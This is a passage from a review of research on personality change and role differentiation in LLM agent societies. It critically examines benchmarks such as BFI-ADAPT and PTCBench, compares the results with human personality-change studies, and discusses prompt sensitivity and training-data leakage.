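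*Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, compared AI agents with and without a social-awareness module. The module built profiles of other agents' goals and intentions, which the agents used in setting their own goals. Altera ran three simulations per condition, each with 30 agents who had the same personality traits and the same goal and spent 20 minutes in a village in the video game Minecraft. Agents with the module took on different roles, such as farmer or guard, and mostly kept them, while the roles of agents without it were more alike and did not last.

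This is the most direct evidence that modelling others can make similar agents differ. But removing the module also takes away information about what others are doing, and an agent that doesn't know five others are already farming has no reason to do something else. A useful control would give agents a list of what their neighbours are doing, with no profiles of their intentions. The roles are also not personality traits, since an agent can guard a village without becoming more conscientious. GPT-4o assigned the roles by reading the goals each agent had written.

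Altera also placed a chef among four hungry characters who had different feelings toward the chef. The chef gave the most food to the characters it thought valued it most. But the characters could talk to the chef freely, so it may have only needed to read what they said rather than infer how they felt.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) reports a much larger randomised experiment. In each group, ten GPT-4.1 agents each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers had to add up to a hidden target. They couldn't communicate, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten choose the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so they can reach most targets only if some agents choose different numbers from others.

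Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 with personas, and 200 with personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess. Personas increased the share of groups in which agents' guesses differed consistently, and the extra instruction increased it further. Success rates did not differ significantly.

The comparison between the last two conditions shows that the instruction increased differentiation, but not that theory of mind did. The prompt told agents to consider whether others were guessing higher or lower and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", which is nearly an instruction to take different roles. A better control would have agents reason for just as long about the arithmetic. Riedl also did not test whether the agents' ideas about each other were accurate. A habit of guessing high, like the roles in *Project Sid*, is also not a personality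 trait.

### Values that depend on inferences

The system that links inference most directly to an agent's own values is ASVO, which Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Self-Interest*. The name stands for "autonomous social value-oriented agents". Social value orientation is a psychological measure of how people balance their own interests against those of others. At each step of the simulation:

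1. The model updates scores from 0 to 10 for the agent's eight desires, such as comfort.
2. It estimates the same scores for the other agents from their behaviour. If an agent is out of sight, the model first guesses what it is doing.
3. For the agent and for the others, the software averages the gaps between current and expected scores and adds a constant to keep the result positive. This gives two satisfaction scores.
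4. It converts these into an angle, which stands for the agent's current orientation:

angle = arctan(others' satisfaction ÷ own satisfaction)

5. The model proposes several activities. The agent chooses the one that best satisfies its own desires while keeping the angle within the range for its assigned type, which is altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive.

Suppose Alice's satisfaction is 6 and she estimates Charlie's at 4. Her angle is about 34 degrees. If she had estimated Charlie's at 6, it would be 45 degrees. Changing only her estimate of Charlie changes the orientation the program gives her, which can change what she does next.

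The angle is an odd measure of values, though, because it captures something closer to a temporary state than a stable trait. In psychology, a high orientation means that a person gives weight to other people's welfare. Here the angle also rises when others seem better off, so Alice would look more altruistic just because Charlie seemed better off that day.

The program also limits how far an agent can change. If the angle leaves the range for the agent's type, the next prompt guides the agent back. Lin and colleagues report that average angles stayed within their ranges over six steps. This shows that the rule worked, but it isn't evidence of whether agents would have kept or changed their values without it.

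Lin and colleagues compared ASVO with D2A, an earlier system whose agents have desires but no social value orientation. Language models rated how natural the agents' behaviour was.

| Setting | D2A | ASVO |
|---|---|---|
| School | 3.55 | 4.80 |
| Workplace | 3.15 | 4.82 |
| Family | 4.25 | 4.73 |

The actions of altruistic and prosocial agents were also easier to tell apart from those of the other two types with ASVO than without it. But these comparisons add or remove the estimates of others, the angle and the corrective rule together, so they can't show what the estimates contributed. To isolate the effect of the estimates, the researchers could replace Alice's estimates of Charlie's desires with her estimates of someone else's and keep the rest of the program the same.

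### An experiment that could settle it

An experiment on personality change would have to vary the inference and then measure traits. It could start with agents that share a model and a persona but have different hidden preferences, as in *Mind or Message?*. The harness would choose one of four notes at random for each run and add it to the agent's prompt before each reply.

| Condition | Note added to the prompt |
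|---|---|
| Inference | The agent's own estimate of what its partner wants |
| Truth | The partner's real preferences |
| Wrong partner | An estimate of what a different agent wants |
| Neutral | A note of the same length about the task |

After the last conversation, the researchers would remove all the notes, since these might themselves affect the scores. They would then give the agents a personality inventory and some unrelated choices, and repeat both later. If agents with their own estimates drifted no more than those with neutral notes, the inference step would have had no measurable effect. If notes about the wrong partner caused as much drift as the agents' own estimates, the drift would come from text about other people's wishes rather than from understanding the actual partner.

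A further condition could test whether the partner's reactions cause the personality change. The agents would receive replies recorded in another run, which could not respond to anything they did. If B becomes more outgoing because A laughs at its jokes, most of that change should disappear in this condition.

Researchers with access to the model's weights could also alter its internal representation of the partner's beliefs without adding any text. Either version of the experiment would need many runs, since the effect could be as small as the difference between talking and solo agents in SocCogEval.

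## Does the change resemble human personality change?

Personality change in LLM agents resembles human personality change only loosely. When a prompt describes a life event, such as losing a job, agents' answers to a personality inventory change more than they do when the test is simply repeated. But agents tend to change in similar ways whatever the event, and different personas react more alike than different people do. These experiments described events to one agent at a time. No study appears to have followed a society of agents and compared their development with that of people.

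### How much people change

Personality can be stable in the sense that people keep their ranking relative to each other, or in the sense that the average stays the same. If everyone became more conscientious by the same amount, the average would rise but the ranking would not change.

Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) measured the stability of the ranking in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* by combining 3,217 correlations between earlier and later trait scores from 152 studies. Over 6.7 years, the correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Personality stability and change* combines newer studies, in which the correlations levelled off earlier, in young adulthood.

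People's average personality traits change slowly with age. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight long-running surveys with 166,971 participants and found that average trait scores differed by only about 0.02 standard deviations from one year of age to the next. These differences can add up over a lifetime. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion falls by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rises by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. These changes are about as large as those in self-esteem or life satisfaction. Most of the 887 Americans surveyed expected personality to be more stable, so intuition is a poor guide to whether an agent's personality changes too much.

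### What life events do to people

Life events explain little of this change. *Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) examined ten events in seven surveys with 196,256 participants. It compared each person's traits at different times before and after an event, and used people who had not experienced the event to help estimate the effects of age. The average effect on a Big Five trait was 0.05 standard deviations. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.7, that is 0.035 points, about the same as if one person in three changed one of nine answers by one point.

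Some effects were consistent across the surveys. People became more conscientious and less neurotic after starting a new job, and less open after getting married or having a child. Some changes began before the event, with people already slightly more agreeable and conscientious two years before their wedding.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023), found somewhat larger effects. It combined 44 studies with 121,187 participants, who took the second test an average of 2.45 years after the first. Conscientiousness rose by 0.15 standard deviations after people started a relationship, and openness fell by 0.18 after they married. Retirement and the death of a spouse had no significant effect on any of the five traits. Haehner and colleagues could not confirm the rise in conscientiousness after a new relationship.

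Such disagreements are common. *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change* (Oeltjen and Kandler, 2026) compared four reviews of this research, including these two, and found no effect that appeared in all four. Only five effects appeared in at least three, including a rise in conscientiousness after starting work. Two reviews reported opposite effects of a new relationship on agreeableness. Any test of whether agents change like people therefore depends on which review it uses as its benchmark.

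### A hundred personas and eleven events

The most detailed test is by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*. They wrote 100 personas by combining two genders, five world regions and ten personality types. Each type is very high or very low on one Big Five trait and moderate on the others. The descriptions never name the traits. A highly conscientious persona, for example, is described as keeping detailed to-do lists and feeling uncomfortable when things are unfinished.

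Each persona went through 11 events, separately, on 11 models:

1. The model answered the BFI-44 in character, at temperature zero.
2. In a new conversation, the prompt announced an event in a sentence or two, such as "You've retired. Today was your last day at work after decades."
3. The prompt asked how the persona felt, and the model wrote a reflection.
4. The model answered the BFI-44 again, with the event and the reflection still in the prompt.

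Eleven events and five traits make 55 pairs. The researchers used a 2017 review by Jule Specht to assign an expected direction of human change to 27 of them, such as a rise in conscientiousness after a promotion. For the other 28, people show no strong change or the direction depends on circumstances.

The agents changed about as often where the review gives no clear human change as where it does. In the typical pair with an expected direction, between 44 and 84 per cent of personas changed, depending on the model, compared with between 42 and 82 per cent in the typical pair without one. A persona counted as changed if its trait score moved by more than 0.1 points. This threshold is low, because on every trait except openness a one-point change in a single answer exceeds it.

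To check the direction, Wang and colleagues calculated a match rate:

match rate = personas that moved in the human direction ÷ personas that moved at all

Suppose that after a promotion, 60 of the 100 personas become more conscientious, 20 become less so and 20 stay within 0.1 points of their first score. People become more conscientious after a promotion, so the match rate is 60 of the 80 personas that changed, or 75 per cent. The rate would also be 75 per cent if only three personas rose, one fell and 96 did not change, because it measures only the direction of change among the personas that changed.

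Random movement would produce a score of 50 per cent, and the models scored between 52 and 61 per cent overall. They did best on starting work (49 to 96 per cent) and worst on retirement (0 to 39 per cent). After retirement, the personas usually became more conscientious, whereas people become less so, according to the review.

### The same reaction to almost everything

The results for single traits suggest why. For each trait, the table shows the median percentage across models of personas whose score rose and of personas whose score fell. The expected human direction is in brackets.

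| Event | Conscientiousness | Openness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting work | 58 / 7 (up) | 22 / 46 (none) | 17 / 37 (down) |
| Promotion | 69 / 5 (up) | 24 / 45 (up) | 13 / 46 (down) |
| Unemployment | 45 / 10 (down) | 20 / 48 (down) | 43 / 17 (none) |
| Retirement | 64 / 7 (down) | 13 / 60 (none) | 9 / 49 (none) |
| Divorce | 34 / 20 (none) | 17 / 49 (up) | 66 / 14 (none) |
| Chronic illness | 33 / 17 (down) | 16 / 53 (down) | 49 / 14 (up) |

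After each of the 11 events, including the five not shown here, more personas rose in conscientiousness than fell, and more fell in openness than rose. A model that usually raises conscientiousness whatever the event will match people after a promotion, when conscientiousness is supposed to rise, but not after retirement, when it is supposed to fall. A match after promotion is therefore weak evidence that the model has captured what a promotion does to people. Neuroticism, however, rose after unemployment, divorce, childbirth and illness and fell after the other seven events, so the direction of its change did depend on the event, roughly according to how stressful the event sounds.

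What counts as a failure also depends on the answer key. Bühler and colleagues found no significant effect of retirement, so the expected fall in conscientiousness is doubtful, though a rise in most personas would be wrong either way. The key lists no strong change in conscientiousness after a new relationship or a divorce, but Bühler and colleagues found a small rise after both, so some of the changes counted as unfounded may also occur in humans.

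Wang and colleagues turned the test into a benchmark, BFI-ADAPT, which gives each of the 27 pairs a score:

pair score = agreement × (2 × one-sidedness − 1) × match

Agreement measures how similar the answers are before and after the event, where 1 means identical and 0 means no more similar than chance. One-sidedness is the share of changed answers that moved in the more common direction minus the share that moved in the other. Match is 1 if the more common direction is the human one and 0 otherwise. If agreement is 0.8 and 75 of 100 changed answers moved in the human direction, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.4. Among 14 models, the average score over the 27 pairs ranged from 0.04 for InternLM3-8B to 0.35 for Gemini 3 Flash. The score doesn't measure how large the changes are or how much personas differ in their reactions, so a high score would not be enough to show human-like development.

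### Too small and too similar?

Wang and colleagues conclude that even shifts in the right direction usually fall short of human ones. They took the human range to be 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations (0.035 to 0.14 points on the inventory's scale). Depending on the model, only 11 to 16 per cent of individual responses fell within that range, while 21 to 40 per cent were in the wrong direction, 10 to 32 per cent were too large, and 15 to 54 per cent were too small.

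This comparison is flawed because the human range describes averages over many people, while the researchers applied it to one persona at a time. A trait score on the BFI-44 can only change in steps of 0.1 points or slightly more, so every response in the "too small" group must come from a persona whose score did not change at all. A response falls within the human range only if the score moved by exactly one step. Even among humans, an average effect of 0.035 points would consist mostly of larger individual rises and falls that nearly cancel out. Comparing the average shift of all 100 personas with the human average would be fairer.

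The evidence that personas react too similarly is better. For a typical event and trait, the changes of the 100 personas had a standard deviation of 0.19 points. Wang and colleagues compare this with a human range of 0.5 to 0.8 and report that the models compress the differences between personas three- to four-fold. Their human range describes how much people's trait scores differ, however, and not how much people's changes differ. The second figure can be estimated from the retest correlation:

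spread of changes = spread of scores × √(2 × (1 − correlation))

Bühler and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.64 between tests in their studies. With that correlation and a spread of 0.7 points in scores, human changes have a spread of about 0.59 points, still three times that of the personas' changes. But the human figure includes measurement error and the effects of everything else that happened to people between the tests, whereas the personas had experienced a single event a moment earlier. The true difference in spread could therefore be much smaller.

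Gender and world region made almost no difference to how the personas changed. *Individual Differences in Event-Related Personality Changes*, a review of 23 studies, reports that psychologists have not yet found a replicable set of characteristics that explain why people react differently to the same event. It is therefore hard to call the personas' result another departure from human development, as Wang and colleagues do.

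### Noise, wording, behaviour and time

The researchers also ran four checks on eight models, only one of which was among the 11 in the main analysis.

The agents first took the inventory twice with no event in between. Their trait scores changed by an average of 0.03 to 0.08 points, compared with 0.10 to 0.24 after an event and a reflection. In every model, scores changed more after the event than on the retest, by a factor of 1.6 to 9. Announcing the event without asking for a reflection had about the same effect, so the agents did not have to interpret what had happened for their scores to change.

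Next, they reworded the events, and the average change kept its direction in 80 to 93 per cent of the 55 pairs. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on particular phrases. It is weaker evidence that each event has its own effect, since a general tendency to become more conscientious and less open would also persist after rewording. Replacing the event with an uneventful description of the same length would show how much of the change any new text would produce.

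The third check compared the inventory with behaviour. The models made ten decisions in concrete scenarios before and after each event. Changes in trait scores barely correlated with changes in these decisions (0.003 to 0.105), and the correlation was distinguishable from zero in only three of the eight models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* also found weak links between Big Five answers and behaviour.

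The models took the inventory again after three turns of unrelated conversation. Of the changes that had exceeded retest noise, 63 to 85 per cent kept their direction. Three turns is a very short time, and the event was presumably still in the prompt. The human studies measured people months or years later, so the agents' shifts may be closer to changes of state than of trait.

### PTCBench

Another benchmark produced much larger shifts. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, with the NEO-FFI before and after describing a situation to them. Six of the 12 situations were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and the other six were life events. The questions came one at a time, with the answer options in random order, and the tests yielded 39,240 trait records.

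Divorce and unemployment had the strongest effects. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, on a scale that goes up to 60. Each trait has 12 questions, so a rise of 11.6 means that the average answer moved by almost one point out of five. Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12 points.

The instructions are one likely reason these shifts were so much larger than those of Wang and colleagues' personas. The PTCBench prompt includes an instruction to take the situation into account when answering, whereas Wang and colleagues asked for the ratings without mentioning the event again. A model instructed to consider a divorce, for example, may reasonably treat this as a cue to change its answers.

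Yu and colleagues conclude that models often get the direction of human change right but exaggerate its size, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The models' direction is plausible for some events, but the comparison of sizes is unreliable. The human figures, all about 0.1 or less, are probably in standard deviations, while some of the models' figures appear to be in points on the scale. The figures for Claude are also inconsistent. Its average effect for divorce is 0.071 in the table that compares models with people, but the text reports the falls of more than 12 points.

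The results for AutoGen show how much the surrounding software can affect personality change. AutoGen's conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places, while that of GPT-4o-mini, the model it ran on, fell by about 2 points when the researchers tested it directly. However, *Exploring Personality Trait Change of LLM-Based AI Systems*, which describes an earlier version of the benchmark called LLMPTBench, reports that AutoGen was one of the systems whose traits hardly changed. This difference between the two versions suggests that the benchmark's results depend on details of the set-up, so neither version reliably shows how stable AutoGen agents are.

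### Six days at work

People also vary from day to day, and a realistic agent should do the same. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) tested this with 300 invented employees over six working days. Each employee had Big Five scores drawn from population norms. One language model then wrote a portrait of each employee and a daily account of what happened to them. Another 36 models read the same accounts and rated four states at the end of each day: engagement with work, creativity, trust in the team, and psychological safety (the feeling that it is safe to take risks in front of colleagues). Thirty-four of these models produced complete data.

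On average, the models matched published research on the direction of 84.3 per cent of the relations between traits and states. Conscientious employees in the simulation were more engaged at work, for example, as conscientious people tend to be. Some of this agreement may have been built in, because the researchers used published relations to calculate each employee's usual level of the four states from their traits.

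The models did much worse at reproducing how strongly a person reacts to a particular day. A within-person correlation measures this by comparing people with their own average, for example by checking whether an employee is less engaged than usual on days with more work than usual. These correlations range from 0.20 to 0.70 in people but were around 0.05 in the simulation. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it accounts for, so the day's events accounted for 4 to 49 per cent of the daily variation in people but only about 0.25 per cent in the simulated employees.

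Larger models were no better at this. Repeated ratings of the same accounts correlated at 0.97, so random variation in the ratings was not the cause. Changing the temperature or the prompt made no difference. Vaid and Whillans conclude that the weakness is inherent in the simulation, but it may lie in the written accounts. All the models read the same accounts, and if their author barely mentioned an employee's heavy workload, no model could have reacted to it strongly. Having several models write the accounts would test this.

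In 26 of the 34 models, the balance between lasting differences among the simulated employees and daily fluctuation was close to the human one. Their moods varied by a realistic amount, but for the wrong reasons or for none. Measuring only the size of the fluctuations would not reveal this.

### From described events to a shared world

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the events or had a model write them in advance. The agents could not avoid an unpleasant colleague or lose a friend by being rude, and nobody reacted to what they did. The experiments therefore cannot show how personalities develop in an agent society.

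In a simulated village, an event still reaches the model as text. A memory such as "B lost the bakery" is much like the announcements in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so any general habit in how the model responds to events will affect the villagers too. If most villagers were more conscientious and less open after a month, village life might not be the cause, because personas in the experiment changed in the same way after a one-line announcement of almost any event. In SocCogEval's Riverton scenario, agents that talked became less open than agents that did nothing. A tendency to become less open after any new experience could have contributed to that difference. Giving some agents a series of unrelated, solitary events would show how much of the change would happen without social interaction.

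A shared world could also produce more human-like change than a single announcement does. According to one theory that Haehner and colleagues describe, events change people by altering what they do every day. For example, someone with a new job has to be punctual every day, and punctuality becomes a habit. An agent society can supply that repetition, because agents act daily, face the consequences and store both in memory. Researchers could test the theory by telling two copies of an agent that they have the same new job and letting only one of them go to work. If both changed equally, the change would be due to the announcement rather than the daily routine.

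### Unlike people, but possibly real

Whether agents change as people do is a separate question from whether they really change. A model could earn a perfect score on BFI-ADAPT by drawing on psychological literature in its training data. For example, it could fill in the questionnaire as a person would be expected to after a promotion, even if the promotion had no lasting effect on the agent.

A change that doesn't resemble human personality change could still be real. Conscientiousness rose after every kind of event, including retirement, a pattern with no known human counterpart. If the rise also appeared in the agents' decisions and lasted after the event had dropped out of the prompt, it would be a real regularity in how these systems develop that human psychology would not have predicted. So far the effect on decisions is weak, and nobody in these studies has removed the event and tested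 the agents again.

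## Do the prompt and the training data dictate the result?

Prompts and training data shape every result in an agent society, and in some published simulations they produce much of the effect. Deleting one instruction cut the share of agents who believed a piece of fake news from 56 to 33 per cent. Rewriting a persona as a bullet list lowered cooperation by 75 percentage points. Few experiments on personality change have undergone such checks. Some objections about prompts and training data apply fully to these experiments, but others are weaker when the agents start out identical.

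### How a result gets in beforehand

A result can look emergent even though it came from the prompt or the training data. The instructions may tell agents to produce it. The model may recognise the experiment and reproduce the outcome described in its training data. Or a pattern may be so common in that data that the model continues it without recognising any experiment. Each of the invented prompts below would favour personality change in one of these ways.

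| Problem | Prompt | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Leading instructions | "The people you meet change who you are. After each conversation, reflect on how you have grown." | "After each conversation, write down anything you may need later." |
| Recognition | "You are one of ten identical agents. You will take a personality test before and after living together." | "You live in a village with nine others. Their messages appear below." |
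| Training data | "You are a shy recruit starting three months of basic training." | "You are starting three months of work with the same five people." |

The rewrites work fairly well against leading instructions and recognition if the researcher keeps the personality test out of the agent's memory, but they work less well against training data. Many stories feature shy recruits who toughen up, and leaving out the word "recruit" removes the cue but not what the model learned from them.

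Human participants can cause a similar problem when they act on cues about what an experimenter hopes to find. Psychologists call these cues demand characteristics. In Orne's 1959 study of hypnosis, the effect appeared only in participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), which cites Orne's study, examined how often simulations have such problems, using 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six principles. The percentages exclude studies that reported too little to judge.

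| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds, values or personalities | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to what others do, not to statistics that the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information over time | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Prompts contain only what the simulation needs to run | 46.7% |
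| Unawareness | Agents cannot work out the hypothesis or design | 37.7% |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on data from people, not on theoretical models | 36.1% |

At least 91.1 per cent of the studies broke one or more principles, and only 14 satisfied all six. This figure is too harsh for research on personality change in agents. Under the Profile principle, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami's identical agents would count as a flaw, although they are the point of the experiment. The researchers who proposed the principles accept this, and say that these don't apply to studies that only test whether a society of machines shows some behaviour. Minimal-Control and Unawareness still matter in such studies, because they concern whether the behaviour comes from the agents or the experimenter.

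To test Unawareness, the researchers showed each study's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the simulation was for. The models were right in 65.2 per cent of cases. In a pilot with 39 papers and older models, the figure was 50.8 per cent. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models improve, but the two samples also contained different papers. Models identified the purpose of bargaining games 95 per cent of the time, but only 25 per cent of the time for the sample's ten open-ended societies, the type of study closest to Smallville.

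A model that can guess a study's purpose when asked may not think about it during the simulation. In one study, though, agents named the psychological theory being tested as they reasoned about whom to like.

The evidence on Minimal-Control is less reliable. The six models flagged 50.6 per cent of prompts as steering agents towards the result, but GPT-5.6 flagged 72 per cent and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27 per cent. The models also tended to count an assigned Big Five personality as steering, which human reviewers did not.

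The researchers then reran five published experiments with the flaws removed:

- **Fake news.** The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that sentence, the share of believers fell from 56.1 to 32.8 per cent.
- **Friends and enemies.** Groups of three agents had tended towards balanced relationships, in which, for example, the enemy of an enemy is a friend. When agents had to infer relationships from conversation instead of reading a list of them, balanced groups fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent.
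- **Telephone game.** Messages passed along a chain of agents lost their meaning faster once the prompt no longer told agents to be "as accurate as possible".
- **Herd behaviour.** Agents changed their answers less often when they talked to their peers than when the prompt stated how many had chosen each option.
- **Network growth.** A few agents still ended up with very many friends, even when newcomers could no longer see how many friends each agent had. This result survived.

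Most of these effects shrank, and none of the figures shows a clear reversal, although the paper says that effects often "vanish or reverse". The fake-news rerun is the cleanest comparison because it changed only one sentence. In the herd experiment, conversation may simply have put less pressure on agents than a stated majority did. At least four of the reruns used models from 2024 or earlier.

### Small changes, large differences

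A result can also depend on choices that nobody thought important. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that a claim should be no stronger than its robustness checks support. They had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They gave every agent the persona of a strategic player who wanted to maximise its own payoff, and varied only whether the description was a paragraph, a bullet list or a table.

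*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, extended the experiment. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2 per cent of moves when their persona was written as a paragraph and in 23.0 per cent when it was written as a bullet list. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
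|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Wording of the game, such as moral or risk language | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the memory | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Gemini's 9.0 and the last three figures in the bottom row are not statistically significant.

Interaction increased the effect of persona format in three of the four models and reduced it in the fourth, DeepSeek. Against opponents with fixed strategies, changing the persona from a paragraph to a bullet list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points, about a third of the effect when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other. The researchers call this amplification a butterfly effect. If the list makes one agent defect a little sooner, its partner may retaliate, and the difference grows.

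In a simulated social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions, GPT-5.2 agents took the same type of action 99.7 per cent of the time when their personas were written as prose instead of bullet points. But they directed it at the same agent only 55 per cent of the time, and the network was less divided by opinion with prose personas.

Robustness checks also need repeating. With GPT-5.2, the first paper found that showing agents more recommended posts significantly increased clustering by opinion, but changing how often agents were active did not. The second paper reports the opposite.

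Some sensitivity to the prompt is acceptable. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 small open models and separated changes in the prompt's form from changes in its content. Changes in content, such as a selfish persona, significantly affected behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes in form did so in only 8 of 71, but some of those effects were very large. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points.

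When an experiment gives two groups the same prompt format, the format cannot by itself explain why they differ, but it can still determine whether they differ at all. Zheng and colleagues' talking agents drifted more than their silent ones. All of the agents had the same system prompt, though, and a bulleted version might have given a larger effect or none.

### When the story outweighs the persona

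The setting of a simulation can matter more than the agent's persona. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same stages, actions and limits but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a diamond theft. Agents could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. Three models played 1,890 sessions with ten personas.

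The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Agents talked most in the medical story, read most in the computer story and ran the most tests in the crime story. This usually didn't help them. In the medical and crime stories, agents that relied more on the action their story favoured tended to do worse in two of the three models.

Personas did affect behaviour within a story. A classifier could identify an agent's persona from its actions 32 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Its accuracy fell to 10.4 per cent when it was trained on one story and tested on another. The personas that carried over best between stories contained words for concrete actions, such as "prefers learning through conversation". Replacing such words with abstract ones in one persona reduced its consistency across stories by 95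 per cent.

This is a serious problem for any claim that an agent has acquired a trait. If B the baker becomes talkative in a village, part of the reason may be that villagers in fiction gossip. Moving B and its memories to an office would be a fair test. But the games cleared most of the agent's context between stages, so an agent with weeks of memories might depend less on the story.

### Emergent conventions or leaked data?

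The sharpest dispute about training data concerns a game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), which repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. Each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five rounds, and the prompt did not mention a wider population. The whole population nevertheless settled on one letter.

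Some letters won more often than others, even in models whose first choices showed no preference. The researchers traced this collective bias to the way agents responded to their memories. In one case, an agent could choose only M or Q and had failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M. It chose M next 85 per cent of the time. When the letters in this history were swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. The researchers also added agents that always played a different letter, and once there were enough of them, the rest of the population switched to it.

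In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections. First, the simulation code cuts an agent's list of words down to the matching one after a success, which makes further matches more likely. Second, the models may have learned the game from their training data. They gave 14 models a description of the game, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and chose repeating a successful move as the best strategy, and many predicted that the players would converge. Agents that really form a convention would behave the same way as agents that reproduce patterns from their training data.

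Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defended the rule as a standard part of the game that works only within pairs. Different pairs first agree on different letters, so agents that stuck to their first success would prevent agreement across the population. The models also did not seem to be recalling the published experiments, because most of those involve populations and every model, when asked, said that it faced a single opponent. An agent that knows the game still cannot tell from that knowledge which letter will win, or why an established letter should give way to one used by a minority. The researchers conceded that leakage may spoil other experiments, such as those using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer,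 leaving both with nothing if it is rejected. Most models they questioned informally about this game said that they based their choices on the literature.

The reply convincingly rebuts the idea that agents act out a remembered experiment. Training data is still part of the explanation, because the habits of repeating a success, switching after a failure and favouring M over Q all come from the model's training. Interaction determines what group behaviour these habits produce.

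Bin Tareaf's experiments test both sides of the dispute. When all agents saw ten names in the same order, agents on five models agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. The software registered these conventions at interaction 50, the earliest it could. When each agent saw the names in its own random order, they still converged, but took 75 to 129 interactions. The shared order had therefore hidden some real negotiation. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so this flaw does not affect their result.

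A stronger test changes the game so that the answer remembered from the training data is wrong. Human players of the ultimatum game often reject offers below about a third of the sum. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting an offer earned 40 points out of 100, which made it profitable to refuse anything lower. Only one of the 12 models set its minimum acceptable offer at 40. Another, Qwen3-32B, began to reject offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its minimum matched the human one rather than the new payoff.

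### What carries over to personality

Models recognise personality questionnaires easily. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four inventories, and the BFI-44 was among the most familiar. The models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at matching items to what each item measures. When instructed to reach a particular score on an item, GPT-5 missed by 0.1 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7.

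This shows that models can adjust their scores, but it doesn't show that they do so in an ordinary test. Some of the knowledge is also just vocabulary, since anyone who knows the word "talkative" can connect it with extraversion. Models' attempts to reproduce test items from memory were, on average, no closer to the originals than a short definition of the trait.

A model that recognises the test could take a shared shift from the psychological literature, such as the rise in conscientiousness after a promotion, but nothing in that literature determines which of eight identical copies should become the extravert. This is the same argument as the one about letters in the reply, and it supports findings that agents became different from one another better than findings that they all changed in the same way. It supports them only partly, because training on text about leaders and followers may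 lead a model to produce both roles in a group, and chance could then determine which agent takes which role.

An agent can recognise a personality test however many neighbours it has, so the finding that models imagined a single opponent does not rule out recognition here. Barrie and Törnberg's objection to the rule in the code applies to simulations in which the program rewrites each agent's persona, because the rewriting guarantees a change.

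### The case for simulation, and the controls it needs

Defenders of the method have good answers to some of these criticisms. Ye and colleagues point out that human experiments are also sensitive to sampling and measurement, and conclude that simulations need their own checks, as other methods have. Human participants also bring knowledge of research into the laboratory. Barrie and Törnberg cite a study in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts in a coordination game. A researcher can also restart the same simulated society with one sentence changed, which no human study can do.

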